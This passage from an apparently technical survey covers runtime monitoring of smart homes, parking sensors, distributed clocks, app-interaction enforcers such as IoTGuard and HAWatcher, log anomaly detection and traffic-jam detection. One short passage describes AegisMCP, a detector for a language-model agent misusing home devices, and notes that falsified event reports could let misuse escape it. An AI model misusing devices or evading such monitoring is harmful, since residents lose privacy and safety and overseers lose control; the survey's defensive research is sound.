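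If the underlying program is biased, the corrections never stop. Cano and colleagues prove that if the website's software would give one company 65% of the space and the target is 50%, the share of changed decisions settles at 15%. A bank with a biased classifier should repair it, because a repaired classifier can apply the same standard to all applicants, regardless of when they apply. For loans, a monitor that warns the bank and prompts a repair therefore seems better than a permanent shield. A shield is easier to defend for advertisements, where a single changed decision does little harm. A repair can reduce one gap while widening another, as happened with the Adult classifier, whose parity gap almost disappeared while its equal-opportunity gap more than tripled. The bank should therefore monitor both measures after a repair.

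## A smart apartment and a smart car park watched by many small monitors

The company with 75 care homes needs only a few counts from each home every month, so one computer can add them up. Checking a building's events second by second on one computer is harder. Every sensor has to send its readings to that computer, all monitoring stops if it fails, and a single formula may have to cover the whole building.

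There are other ways to organise the monitors. In *Organising LTL monitors over distributed systems with a global clock*, Colombo and Falcone (2016) call the central design orchestration and contrast it with migration, in which the formula travels from device to device and collects the observations it needs. A third design keeps a small monitor on each device or in each room. Each monitor checks part of the norm and passes its verdict to another monitor. The design is hierarchical if verdicts pass from rooms to floors to the whole building.

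### Twenty-two specifications for one resident

El-Hokayem and Falcone (2018), in *Bringing Runtime Verification Home*, tried the hierarchical design on data from Amiqual4Home, a two-floor experimental apartment with 219 sensors and actuators. One person lived there, loosely followed a schedule, and noted when each activity began and ended. The researchers used 27 of the sensors, including door contacts, water meters, motion detectors and a pressure sensor in the bed. They replayed recordings of whole days from 7:30 to 17:30 and read every sensor once a second, for 36,000 steps per day. Because the monitors ran on recordings, they could not have corrected anything that happened in the apartment.

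The 22 specifications are of three kinds:

- Correct devices. When somebody turns on a light switch, the light must come on and stay on until the switch is off again.
- Activities. The resident is cooking, showering, napping and so on. These are not norms, but they turn sensor readings into statements that a norm can use.
- Combinations. Nobody may cook while napping, for example, and there must never be activity on both floors at once, since the apartment has only one resident.

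El-Hokayem and Falcone call such a set a decentralised specification. Each monitor belongs to one component of the system, and its formula may refer only to that component's sensors and the verdicts of other monitors. For example, the fire rule is □(napping → ¬cooking). To check it for 12:00:00, the fire monitor uses the napping and cooking monitors' verdicts for that second. The rule depends only on those verdicts, not on how the monitors reach them, so a designer could replace the cooking monitor with a trained classifier without changing the rule.

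### From a cupboard door to the whole home

The rule about the two floors passes through five levels of monitors. Suppose somebody opens a kitchen cupboard at 12:00:00.

| Monitor | What it reads | When it reports "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Cupboards | Five door sensors | At least one door is open |
| Kitchen activity | Verdicts on presence, tap water, fridge and cupboards | Somebody is in the kitchen and uses the tap, fridge or cupboards within three seconds |
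| Preparing food | Verdicts on kitchen activity and cooking | There is kitchen activity but no cooking |
| Ground floor | Verdicts on six activities | At least one of them is happening |
| Whole home | Verdicts from the two floors | The floors are not both active |

A parallel branch upstairs combines seven activities, including napping and computing. The top monitor takes only two inputs, but a single formula for the same rule would have to refer to all 27 sensors.

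The work of turning a temporal formula of size *n* into a monitor by the standard method can grow doubly exponentially, like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. When El-Hokayem and Falcone tried to build one central monitor for the light switches in three rooms, two standard tools had not finished after an hour. In the hierarchical version, each room has its own small monitor, and the monitor for the home only combines their verdicts.

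Given the same observations, the hierarchy reaches the same verdicts as a single formula, but later. Some of the delay comes from the formulas. The cooking monitor checks whether the cooktop or oven is on within the next five seconds, so it cannot rule out cooking at 12:00:00 until 12:00:05. Detecting a nap requires about 25 seconds of continuous pressure on the bed. Passing verdicts from level to level adds further delay.

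A monitor for a safety property also causes a problem because it reports nothing until the property is violated. The monitor above it stores more and more possible histories until it receives a result. El-Hokayem and Falcone let designers set the upper monitor to extend its records only when a lower one reports a violation. In their test, this cut the largest of these records by as much as 58%.

### Fewer messages, but the same mistakes

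The number of messages grew slowly as the researchers added specifications:

| Monitors running | Messages per second |
|---|---|
| Activities only | 24 |
| Plus activity on each floor and in the home | 39 |
| Plus the rule about the two floors | 41 |
| Plus all the other combinations | 46 |

El-Hokayem and Falcone compare the 46 messages with 54 for a central design, but they calculated the 54 rather than measured it. They added 16 sensors for the ground floor, 11 for the upper floor and 27 for the whole home, so every sensor reports twice. A central monitor that received each reading once and reused it would need only 27 messages a second, fewer than the hierarchy. They ran both designs only for the light switches in two rooms, where the hierarchy sent about two fewer messages a second. They report a similar pattern for computation, which they measured by counting how often the monitors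 simplified a logical expression.

Being able to build the monitors at all is therefore a stronger reason to use the hierarchy than any reduction in messages. The hierarchy could also protect privacy, because the top monitor needs to receive only the fact that somebody is active upstairs, not that the resident is in the shower. The experimental apartment did not have this benefit because all its data went to a central collection point.

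Since both designs give the same verdicts, El-Hokayem and Falcone judged detection against the resident's own notes. Precision is the share of flagged seconds in which the resident had noted the activity, and recall is the share of noted seconds that the monitor flagged. These are some of the results for one day, 31 January 2017:

| Activity | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Using the computer | 98% | 99% |
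| Cooking | 88% | 88% |
| Showering | 100% | 50% |
| Using the toilet | 100% | 18% |
| Napping | 43% | 95% |
| Preparing food | 23% | 77% |
| Reading | 37% | 4% |

The monitor has low recall for showering because it detects running water, while the resident also counted getting in and out. No sensor detects reading, so the monitor infers it when the bedroom light is on and the resident is neither dressing nor napping.

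Such errors pass up the hierarchy. If the resident leaves the bedroom light on and goes downstairs to cook, the monitors will report reading upstairs and cooking downstairs. The top monitor then reports a breach of the two-floor rule, as if a second person were in the apartment. The rule is sound, but the monitor is applying it to a mistake made two levels below.

The hierarchy makes such mistakes easier to repair. Requiring the bedroom light to be off raised the napping monitor's precision from 43% to 100%, with recall at 97%, and no other monitor had to change. Adding the motion detector instead lowered precision to 34% and recall to 14%, because people who are asleep hardly move. Judging by the figures, the researchers seem to have tested the new rule on the same day's data that revealed the problem, so it may do less well on other days. It would also miss anyone who sleeps with the light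 on.

They then applied the fire rule to recordings from another home, where two people had lived for 30 days. With two residents, "no cooking while napping" could apply when either person is in bed or only when both are. The residents broke the first version on 8 of the 30 days, perhaps because one of them made dinner while the other slept. The second version covers the more dangerous case, in which nobody is awake to watch the stove. This home had no sensor on the stove, so "cooking" meant using the fridge, a cupboard or a kitchen drawer.

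El-Hokayem and Falcone suggest that a future system could switch off the cooking equipment when somebody breaks the fire rule. Under the first meaning, with these sensors, it could have cut the power on eight days out of thirty because somebody fetched a glass of milk. Before a designer adds such a correction, the activity monitors at the bottom need to be much more reliable than a daily summary requires.

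### Parking in Los Angeles

An apartment's sensors share a local network, but sensors spread across a city or a forest often run on batteries and send short radio messages at irregular times. *Edge-Based Runtime Verification for the Internet of Things* (Tsigkanos, Bersani and colleagues, 2022) places monitors on "edge" nodes, small computers near the sensors. Each node checks its own properties and sends verdicts to the node above it, so the raw data does not have to travel to the cloud.

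Their introductory example is a network that detects forest fires. A node reports a fire in its area if average temperature and carbon dioxide exceed their thresholds. A regional node warns the authorities if the wind blows from a burning area towards one that is not burning, and a national node declares an emergency if several regions report fires. The example also shows that a norm can change when it is written as a formula. The requirement in words is "more than 3 regions", but fires reported by two regions are enough to satisfy the formula.

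The main case covers parking spots across Los Angeles, which Tsigkanos and colleagues divide into districts and larger parts of the city. When a car enters or leaves a spot, a sensor reports the time, the spot and an identifier for the car. A spot counts as occupied if a car has entered it and none has left since. The properties build on this, in the same first-order temporal logic that served for the GDPR:

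- In a district, the number of occupied spots is above or below its recent average, or cars stay longer or shorter than a set time on average.
- In a larger part of the city, drivers spread out. If two districts are fuller than usual, their neighbour becomes at least as full as usual within a set time.
- In the whole city, these properties hold in every part.

These are service targets, not ethical norms, although a city could use similar comparisons to find out whether it serves some neighbourhoods worse than others. One target is translated into a formula incorrectly. The city operator wants to know how long drivers take to find a spot, but the formula measures how long cars stay parked, and a sensor in a parking spot cannot detect a driver who is still looking for one.

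The edge design again limits what the upper levels receive. A district node needs the cars' identifiers to calculate how long each one stayed, but the node above it needs only "true" or "false". In a central design, one operator would hold a record of where every car had parked.

To measure capacity, the researchers used the Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, and virtual machines on a server. A monitor on its own could process about 45 events a second on the Pi and about 330 on a virtual machine with four processors. They then measured the delay from a sensor event to a verdict at the second level, including the radio network:

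| Set-up | Measured delay |
|---|---|
| Everything on one Raspberry Pi | About a second or less, up to 15 events per second |
| Network software and monitor on separate Raspberry Pis | Hundreds of seconds above 30 events per second |
| Virtual machines in a nearby data centre | Reaches seconds only above 200 events per second |

At fifteen events a second, a single Pi could handle a large district of 27,000 spots if one car enters and one leaves each spot every hour. Bursts are more of a problem. If 10,000 cars leave within five minutes after a concert, the load rises to 33 events a second, and even two Pis would fall minutes behind.

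The experiment used one real sensor and one radio gateway, and software generated the rest of the load. It measured speed and did not test whether the verdicts matched what happened on the street. The design has no remedy for lost messages, and it may discard late ones or treat the events they report as if they had just happened. If a departure message is lost, the monitor counts the spot as occupied until it receives a later one, which distorts the district's average and every verdict that uses it.

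### Rules for each device and for all of them together

In Los Angeles, the designers assigned each part of each property to a level by hand. *A Logical Framework for Reasoning About Local and Global Properties of Collective Systems* (Loreti, 2022) provides a language with built-in local and global levels. The logic Loreti later presented at Shonan also has both levels built in.

In a care home with ten robots, a local property could require each robot to reach a charger before its battery runs out, and a global property could require that at least three robots are always free to answer calls. If all ten go to charge at 14:00, each robot satisfies the local property, but the group violates the global one.

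Loreti gives an exact method for checking such properties on a model of the system, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the size of the formula and of the model. For very large groups there is a statistical method. Del Giudice, Loreti and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Local and Global Properties of Collective Adaptive Systems*, added an algorithm that checks properties in GLoTL, the logic from Shonan, at run time. They demonstrated it on standard textbook systems, so whether it works on real devices remains to be shown.

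A monitor for a global property needs information about the whole group, which a single device rarely has. *STL-GO* (2025) addresses this with a logic for systems whose devices form several networks, such as one for sensing each other and another for exchanging messages. Links may be one-way, so the logic has separate operators for incoming and outgoing links. Its inner level describes one device and its neighbours, and its outer level describes all devices together. An inner formula could require that at least two phones can receive the alarm from a resident's pendant. The pendant's monitor can check such formulas with local information alone.

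### When the clocks disagree

The apartment study assumes that all monitors share a clock, that every message eventually arrives, and that no monitor sends false information. These assumptions are reasonable in one home, where the sensors are on a local network, but the care home's devices may not share a clock.

Suppose the privacy button in room 12 and the camera have separate clocks that can be up to two seconds apart. The button records "privacy requested" at 9.0 s, and the camera records "camera on" at 10.0 s. If the clocks agree, somebody switched on the camera a second after the request, which is a breach. But if the camera's clock is 1.5 seconds ahead, the camera came on at 8.5 s by the button's clock, before the resident asked for privacy. In that case the camera only has to shut down promptly.

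A careful monitor reports a violation only if the norm is broken in every order of events that the timestamps allow, and rules one out only if the norm is kept in every such order. Here the norm is broken in one order and kept in the other, so the verdict stays open. Unlike the earlier "not yet decided", this verdict may never be settled, because later events may not show which of the two came first. If the camera had recorded 11.5 s, the gap would exceed two seconds and the breach would be certain.

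Checking every possible order soon takes a lot of computation. Suppose two devices each record one event a second, and device B's timestamps are always half a second after device A's. If nothing is known about the clocks, ten events on each device can occur in any of the 184,756 orders mentioned at the start. If the clocks differ by at most two seconds, 70,755 orders remain. Each further second of recording multiplies that number by about 3.2, so after a minute there are roughly 10³⁰ possible orders.

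This calculation assumes that the difference between the clocks can change from moment to moment. If the difference stayed constant, only five orders would be possible, even if nobody knew its size. Stable clocks can therefore help a monitor a great deal, provided its designer can justify assuming that they are stable.

A monitor can keep a table instead of going through the orders one by one. The table has an entry for each combination of the numbers of events the devices may have completed, and each entry lists the states the monitor could be in. If each device has ten uncertain events, the table has 11 × 11 = 121 entries for two devices and 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, for ten. In *Distributed Runtime Verification Under Partial Synchrony* (2020), Ritam Ganguly, Anik Momtaz and Borzoo Bonakdarpour keep the search manageable by cutting the trace into short segments. They pass each segment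 to a solver, a program that searches for an order of events that satisfies a set of logical conditions.

It is often better to avoid the uncertainty by using messages, because a device cannot receive a message before another device has sent it. If the button sends each request to the camera, and the camera logs its arrival, the norm can become "the camera must not come on after it has received a request". The camera can check this on its own, without comparing clocks. The request still has to arrive quickly, which the button can check by using its own clock to time the camera's acknowledgement.

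### When monitors can crash

Monitors can also fail. In an asynchronous system, messages and calculations can take arbitrarily long, so a monitor that receives no answer from another cannot distinguish a crash from a delay. If every monitor waited for all the others, one crash would stop the whole group. Each monitor therefore has to give a verdict based on the observations it has received so far.

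This causes trouble when a norm has exceptions. Suppose the camera in room 12 may come on despite a privacy request if a nurse has declared an emergency. The button, the camera and the nurse's phone each have a monitor, and they finish in this order:

1. The button's monitor has seen only the request, so it reports "no breach".
2. The camera's monitor has seen the request and the camera coming on, so it reports "breach".
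3. The phone's monitor has also seen the emergency, so it reports "no breach".

The third monitor is right, but the second has already reported a breach. If the home reacts to any report of a breach, it will switch off a camera that the nurse needs. If it reacts only when all monitors agree, it will miss real breaches, because the button's monitor may have finished before the camera came on. One solution is a third verdict, "permitted by an exception", which overrides "breach". An exception to that exception could require a fourth verdict.

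Pierre Fraigniaud, Sergio Rajsbaum and Corentin Travers proved in 2014 that some properties cannot be monitored with only two verdicts under these conditions. For a group of *n* monitors and any number *k* up to *n*, there is a property that needs at least *k* different verdicts. They also gave a method that uses at most *k* + 1. This matters particularly for ethical rules, because rules like the care robot's consist largely of exceptions that reverse or replace one another.

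Bonakdarpour, working with these three and David Rosenblueth, extended the result to temporal logic in *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification* (2016). An existing version of the logic had four verdicts: true, false, presumably true and presumably false. They showed that four are too few for some formulas and defined a family of logics with 2*k* + 4 verdicts, where *k* depends on the formula. With enough verdicts, the monitors' separate reports can be combined into a consistent answer.

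However, extra verdicts cannot replace missing observations. If the phone's monitor crashes before it reports the emergency to the other two, they will still flag a breach. When a norm has exceptions, as this one does, it is therefore safer for the home to request that a second nurse check the room than to switch off the camera automatically.

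## Smart-home apps whose combined behaviour nobody specified

Even monitors that never crash can miss emergent behaviour, as when the lights and the robot together left a care-home resident waiting. Such behaviour is especially likely in homes where residents install apps from several developers. For example, one app might warm the living room before the resident returns from work, while another opens the windows when the room is hotter than 25 °C. On a mild day, the heater can warm the room above that limit, and the windows then open while nobody is home.

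*Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) described early on how apps can cause harm together even when each has only the permissions it needs. *SHACR* (2026), which presents a semi-autonomous system for resolving conflicts between home automation rules, gives an example with three rules at the entrance to an apartment. Each rule seems fine when read alone, but together they can unlock the front door. The first rule's action sets off the motion sensor, the second rule treats motion as a sign that somebody is present and sets a flag, and the third unlocks the door if the flag is set and it is daytime.

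### Joining the apps into one graph

*IoTGuard* (Celik, Tan and McDaniel, 2019) describes an enforcer for such interactions. It works with SmartThings, Samsung's platform for connecting household devices, and IFTTT, a service for writing "if this, then that" rules that link devices to online services such as Twitter.

One of their examples concerns a resident who is away and wants the house to look occupied:

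1. A rule switches the living-room light on and off in the evening.
2. A "welcome home" app sets the house to "home" mode whenever that light comes on.
3. Another app responds to "home" mode by turning on the heater and the slow cooker and unlocking the patio door.

The rule that was meant to deter burglars therefore unlocks the door for them.

To prevent this, IoTGuard changes each app's code before the resident installs it. It adds about 20 lines to an average SmartThings app of 220 lines, plus about 20 more for sending messages. The changed app has to report the event that started it, the action it is about to take and any conditions on that action, and it acts only if IoTGuard approves.

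IoTGuard stores each app's reports as a graph with arrows from events to actions. When one app's action is the event that starts another app, IoTGuard joins their graphs. In the example, the joined graph contains a path from "light on" through "home mode" to "patio door unlocked". One of IoTGuard's policies requires the door to be locked whenever the resident is out, so IoTGuard rejects the last step.

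Of the 36 policies, 30 concern particular devices, such as the rule that the heater and the air conditioner must not run at the same time. Four are general, such as a ban on apps that trigger each other in an endless loop. The other two concern online services. One prohibits events that anybody can cause from controlling a device, and the other prohibits making private information public.

Celik and colleagues first tested IoTGuard on 20 flawed apps and rules they had written themselves, and it stopped all 12 violations. In one of these tests, smoke turned on the lights, the lights set "home" mode, and "home" mode locked the door, which could have trapped people in a fire.

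They then ran 35 official SmartThings apps and 30 published IFTTT rules in a simulated home with 29 devices. No SmartThings app broke a policy by itself, which they attribute to Samsung's strict vetting. One IFTTT rule broke a policy by switching on a light whenever anybody tweeted #ChristmasSpirit. When the apps shared devices, IoTGuard blocked 18 unsafe or unwanted states according to the detailed results, though the abstract gives 16.

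Six of those 18 states were only repeated commands, such as telling a light to turn on when it was already on. The researchers also connected apps to every switch that the descriptions allowed, which few residents would do. The study therefore shows that ordinary apps can interact harmfully, but not how often this happens in real homes.

IoTGuard's checks are fast enough for household use. Without them, an app took 520 milliseconds on average to get from an event to an action. The checks added about 90 milliseconds for a single app and 122 milliseconds for ten interacting apps, while a physical device often needs more than a second to carry out a command.

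However, IoTGuard would probably miss the link between the heater and the windows, because it joins apps through a shared device or a shared event, such as a change of mode. The first app's action is "heater on" and the second app's event is "temperature above 25 °C", and only the air in the room connects them. The graph therefore has no arrow between the two, and no path from the empty house to the open windows. Ding, Hu and Cheng designed a later enforcer, IoTSafe, to capture such physical interactions.

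### Learning what usually goes together

A graph built from app reports also cannot reveal a broken device. If a smart plug reports that it is off while a faulty switch inside it keeps the heater running, every app has behaved correctly. Fu, Zeng and Du (2021), in *HAWatcher*, detect such faults by learning which events and states normally occur together. Their system uses three kinds of correlation:

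- Some come from the apps' code. If an app turns on the light when somebody moves, "light on" should follow "motion".
- Some come from physics. If a plug's power reading is high, the plug should be on.
- Some come from habits. If a resident's presence sensor reports that she is back, the front door should open within a minute.

HAWatcher generates candidate correlations from the types of device in each room and tests them against the home's event log. In the largest of the four test homes, it tested 2,398 candidates on three weeks of data, and 130 remained.

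HAWatcher also uses the apps' code to correct mistakes in what it learns from the log. Suppose an app turns on the porch light when the front door opens after sunset, and the residents always came home after dark during the training period. From the log alone, HAWatcher would learn that the light comes on whenever the door opens, and it would raise a false alarm if someone came home before sunset. The app's code includes the sunset condition, so HAWatcher discards the simpler correlation.

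Once trained, HAWatcher runs a simulation of the home alongside the real one. When an event arrives, it checks whether the other devices are in the expected states and waits up to 60 seconds for any event that should follow. The faulty plug triggers an alarm because its power reading is high while its reported state is "off".

Six students lived in the four homes. After the three weeks of training, Fu and colleagues tested the system for a week with simulated faults and attacks. They inserted and deleted log entries, cut the power to lamps and covered bulbs with paper. Here precision refers to the alarms and recall to the simulated anomalies:

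| Home | Devices | Apps | Precision | Recall | False alarms in the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 17 | 97.8% | 94.1% | 4 |
| 2 | 19 | 11 | 94.9% | 96.9% | 13 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 92.7% | 93.4% | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 96.6% | 90.2% | 5 |

HAWatcher raised four false alarms in home 1, while two standard methods that learn from the log alone raised 722 and 1,116. HAWatcher needs both the code and the log to perform this well. Its recall in home 1 fell to 16.7% with correlations from the code alone, and was 88.6% with correlations from the log alone.

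The precision figures would be lower in an ordinary week, because the researchers simulated most kinds of anomaly dozens of times. Apart from the simulated cases, HAWatcher raised 13 alarms in home 1, none of them caused by an attack. Nine came from late sensor messages, which Fu and colleagues count as real faults. The other four came from residents standing outside the front door for more than a minute or leaving it open.

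HAWatcher also doesn't solve harmful combinations. Fu and colleagues assume that the installed apps contain no malicious or conflicting rules. If "home" mode unlocked the patio door every evening during training, HAWatcher would learn to treat this as normal. It would probably learn nothing about the heater and the windows, since a room takes longer than 60 seconds to warm up.

### High scores on old logs

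Operators of data centres have used similar methods for years, because their systems write far more log messages than people can read. A program first reduces each message to a template by removing details such as file names and addresses. A model then learns the usual order of templates from normal operation. *An Overview of Log-Based Anomaly Detection Techniques* describes a common design in which the model uses the last few templates to list the most probable next ones, and the detector flags the next message if its template is not on the list. After "file opened", for example, the list might contain "file read", "file written" and "file closed", so the detector would flag "file deleted".

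Such detectors have often scored close to 100% on public data sets, but re-evaluations since 2024 suggest that the tests were too easy. *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (2024) examined six public data sets and found that most anomalies had little to do with the order of events and that simple techniques could detect them. HDFS, one of the most popular data sets, comes from a distributed file system and, according to *OMLog* (2024), covers only 38.7 hours, contains few types of message and shows no change over time.

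Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, measured how much the scores depend on how researchers divide the data. Researchers usually assign sessions to training and testing at random. With this split, 99.95% of the test sessions in HDFS contained exactly the same number of each type of event as some training session, so a detector could do well by recognising sessions it had practically seen before.

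Xiao and colleagues therefore also tested the detectors on HDFS sessions whose event counts did not occur in training. For BGL, the log of a supercomputer, they trained on the first 70% of the log and tested on the rest. The table shows F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector:

| Detector | HDFS, random | HDFS, new patterns | BGL, random | BGL, later period |
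|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that learns the order of events | 0.993 | 0.502 | 0.916 | 0.282 |
| Simple statistical model of event counts | 0.989 | 0.934 | 0.976 | 0.423 |
| Decision trees using the words in the messages | 0.998 | 0.318 | 0.955 | 0.492 |

The simple model did best on new HDFS patterns, although the averages for the other two varied widely between runs. Every detector did badly on the later part of BGL. One likely reason is that 1,222 of the log's 2,746 templates first appeared after the training period.

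The more complex models can still be useful despite these results. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) compared unsupervised methods and found that only the two based on deep learning reliably detected contextual anomalies, in which an ordinary message appears in the wrong place. Whether a home needs such a model depends on which anomalies matter there.

Fu and colleagues tested HAWatcher on a week of data recorded after the training weeks, which is stricter than testing on a random split. But one week is too short to show how the system copes with winter, a new baby or a resident who starts working nights. When the researchers altered five automation rules, however, HAWatcher read the new code and raised no false alarms, while one standard method raised 10 to 30 per change.

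### One breach among 5,000 events

Even a detector that keeps its accuracy over time has a problem if breaches are rare. Suppose a home produces 5,000 events a day, and one of them is a real breach. The detector catches 95% of breaches and flags 1% of harmless events, which sounds accurate. On an average day it raises:

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 correct alarms
- 4,999 × 0.01 ≈ 50 false alarms

The share of alarms that are real is 0.95 / (0.95 + 50), or about 1.9%. Even if the detector caught every breach, the share would rise only to 2.0%, because almost all the alarms come from the 4,999 harmless events.

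What matters is the false alarm rate. The next table keeps the 5,000 events, the one breach and the 95% detection rate, and uses false alarm rates from Fu and colleagues' tests alongside the 1% of the example:

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 11.44% (the worse standard method, home 1) | 572 | 0.2% |
| 1% (the example) | 50 | 1.9% |
| 0.42% (HAWatcher, home 3) | 21 | 4.3% |
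| 0.04% (HAWatcher, home 1) | 2 | 32% |

One breach a day is also far more than most homes would have. Home 1 had four false alarms in a week, or about 17 a month. If it had one real breach a month, only about 5% of its alarms would be real, even with the best detector in the table.

This limits what a system should do automatically. In the example with 50 false alarms, a system that acts on every alarm makes about 53 wrong corrections for each right one. Automatic correction is worthwhile only if a right correction prevents more than 53 times as much harm as a wrong one causes. Turning on a hall light automatically might be worthwhile, because a mistake does almost no harm. Cutting the power to the kitchen probably would not be, because the residents would lose power there 50 times a day.

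If a second, independent detector with the same error rates has to confirm each alarm, false alarms fall from 50 a day to one every two days, and about 64% of the remaining alarms are real. However, the pair catches only 90% of breaches. Two detectors that both learn from residents' habits are not independent, because a birthday party will probably set off both. A better second check would use other evidence, such as a power reading or a written policy.

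IoTGuard intervenes only when the apps' behaviour matches a policy, so it doesn't flag a fixed percentage of harmless events by chance. But if a policy is wrong, IoTGuard will make the same mistake every time the situation occurs.

### Blocking an action or asking the resident

Celik and colleagues give an example of a wrong policy. A resident on holiday has arranged for a security service to enter the house during a set period, but a policy keeps the door locked while she is away. IoTGuard blocks the unlock command, so the guard cannot get in. If he has come because of a burst pipe, blocking the command may cause more damage than unlocking the door would have.

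IoTGuard can also ask the resident to allow or deny each action. Celik and colleagues consider this less secure, because people may approve actions without understanding the warnings, and a sleeping resident cannot answer. Frequent false alarms would also tire residents, just as they would tire the care home's nurses.

The effect of asking also depends on what happens while the system waits. IoTGuard holds the action until it gets an answer. This is safe in the test where smoke led to a locked door, because the door stays unlocked. Waiting would be dangerous if the action were opening the valve that supplies the sprinklers.

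Two safety policies can also conflict over that valve. One app opens it when there is smoke, and another closes it when a sensor detects a water leak. In a fire, water from the sprinklers could set off the leak sensor, and the second app would then cut off the supply. IoTGuard cannot determine which action to block, so it requires the resident to choose in advance. If she has not chosen, it either enforces the first matching policy, which in this example keeps the water running, or asks her when the conflict occurs. Asking her when she installs the apps is much better, because she then has time to think about the answer.

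For most homes, blocking therefore makes sense when the policy is clear and the blocked state is safe to remain in, as with a patio door that stays locked. When the evidence is only an unusual pattern, a message to the resident is usually better, but it has to help her decide what to do. *SmartBench* (2026) notes that earlier detectors rarely give users guidance on what to do next, and it tests whether language models can handle anomalies in the home. HAWatcher's correlations could supply the content of such a message, for example "The heater is drawing power although its plug is switched off."

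Better testing before installation could also reduce alarms. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) uses a language model to simulate residents, because earlier methods of analysing smart-home security reproduced human behaviour poorly. A simulated resident who chats outside the front door for two minutes could have exposed one cause of the false alarms in home 1. These simulations will still miss habits that the model does not produce.

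### The monitor watches the household

A monitor has to record normal behaviour to detect unusual behaviour. HAWatcher's log for home 1 shows when each of the two residents comes home, when somebody enters the bedroom and how long the lights stay on. Someone who obtained the log could use it to plan a burglary or check up on a partner. For their study, Fu and colleagues used no cameras or microphones, removed identifying information and stored the data on an encrypted drive, but an ordinary household has no ethics board to require these precautions.

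One reply to this objection is to process the data inside the home. Celik and colleagues ran IoTGuard on a local server, partly so that users would not have to trust another cloud provider. It needs little storage (80 kilobytes for 500 events). But the apps themselves ran in the SmartThings cloud, which already received the events, so local monitoring avoided creating a second copy elsewhere without keeping the data in the home.

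*PFirewall* goes further by placing a filter between the devices and the platform. In four real homes, it cut the data sent to the platform by 97% without changing the devices or the platform, and residents could add their own privacy rules. The filtering could conflict with anomaly detection, because HAWatcher gets its events through the platform and would lose most of them. A home that wants both would have to run the detector on the devices' side of the filter, where all events are still available.

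A local monitor can also protect privacy. *AegisMCP* (2025) describes a detector for homes in which a language-model agent controls the devices and uses online services. The detector runs on small computers in the home and checks for misuse, such as a camera streaming without the resident's knowledge, a door unlocked at night or data sent to an unusual destination. It relies on accurate event reports from the software that connects the agent to its tools, so an attacker who could falsify those reports might escape detection.

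Processing data locally does not protect residents from whoever controls the local computer, such as a landlord, a jealous partner or the manager of a care home. Deleting most of the data would help. HAWatcher needs the full log to learn its correlations, but afterwards it needs little more than those correlations, the current state of each device and the last minute of events. It could then delete older events unless they were part of an alarm. The correlations would still reveal something about the residents' habits, and the system would need new logs whenever those habits changed.

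## Traffic and swarms: detecting collective effects and revising the rules

A smart-home enforcer can block a command because the household controls every device. Cars on a public road belong to many people and companies, so a city's program cannot brake them. Drones from several operators in the same airspace pose the same problem. Researchers call such a collection a multi-agent system, in which an agent is any software component, machine or person that acts on its own decisions.

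A traffic jam can form even if every driver obeys the rules. Somebody has to notice the jam before it can be corrected, but no single driver can see the whole road. The drivers then have to choose to change their behaviour, for instance because the fines have changed.

### Detecting a jam from inside the cars

Older methods for detecting emergent behaviour calculate statistics about the system as a whole. In the thesis *Decentralised detection of emergence in complex adaptive systems*, O'Toole (2016) objects that these methods need a central monitor with access to everything and someone who knows in advance which quantities matter. O'Toole's alternative, DETect, runs on each agent and uses only what that agent can observe around it.

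DETect relies on the fact that collective behaviour restricts the agents that take part in it. On an open road, a car's speed has little to do with the speed of the car ahead. In a jam the two speeds are nearly the same. A car can therefore find evidence of a jam in this changed relationship, without any view of the jam itself. O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke (2017), in *Decentralised Detection of Emergence in Complex Adaptive Systems*, describe these steps:

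1. Each agent uses statistical methods to select which of its own properties to monitor, and which properties of its surroundings.
2. It tracks the relationship between them over time.
3. It tests whether the relationship has changed significantly.
4. If so, it exchanges findings with other agents until they agree whether enough of them have experienced a similar change at the same time.
5. If they agree that emergence has occurred, DETect raises an event, and the agent or an outside observer can respond to it.

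The test in step 3 should ignore brief coincidences. A standard way to do this is to keep a running total. Suppose the correlation between a car's speed and that of the car ahead is usually about 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. After each new measurement *r*ₜ, the car updates its total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *r*ₜ − 0.3)

The 0.3 is the usual value plus an allowance for chance variation. The car reports a change when the total passes 1.5. Measurements of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 leave the total at zero, so one high value has no lasting effect. If 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 follow, the total rises to 0.5, 1.1 and 1.7, and the car reports a change.

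Requiring neighbours to agree removes most of the remaining errors. If each car wrongly reports a change 5% of the time, and at least five of ten neighbours must report one, a false agreement will occur by chance only about once in 16,000 checks. As with two detectors in one home, this works only if the errors are independent. When heavy rain starts, all drivers slow down together, and many cars may wrongly report a jam at once.

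The idea of using correlations came from an earlier study, *Towards Decentralised Detection of Emergence in Complex Adaptive Systems* (O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke, 2014), which found in five simulated systems that more agents reported correlations with their surroundings as emergence occurred. O'Toole's thesis then tested DETect on simulations of a flock, of pedestrians walking in opposite directions, and of road traffic. DETect detected the formation of collective behaviour in all three, but detected its end only among the pedestrians and in traffic. Missing the end matters if a correction depends on the detector, because a city that lowers the speed limit when a jam forms, for example, also has to know when to raise it.

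*A Hierarchical Framework with Spatio-Temporal Consistency Learning for Emergence Detection* (2024) criticises existing detectors for missing spatial patterns and nonlinear relationships between agents. For example, the correlation between two quantities can be zero when one rises and then falls as the other increases. The framework trains a model to represent both the individual agents and the system as a whole, and its developers report more accurate detection than earlier methods on three data sets.

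Even if DETect were more accurate, it would not show whether a collective behaviour is good or bad. Pedestrians who meet in a corridor tend to sort themselves into lanes, which lets everybody walk faster, whereas a traffic jam slows everybody down. DETect reports both as emergence, so, as with anomaly detection, somebody still has to judge what it finds.

### Fines that change with the traffic

A city that wants fewer cars on a road can close it or fine drivers who use it. Closing the road makes the violation impossible, which researchers call regimentation. A fine is a sanction, which leaves drivers free to break the rule and pay.

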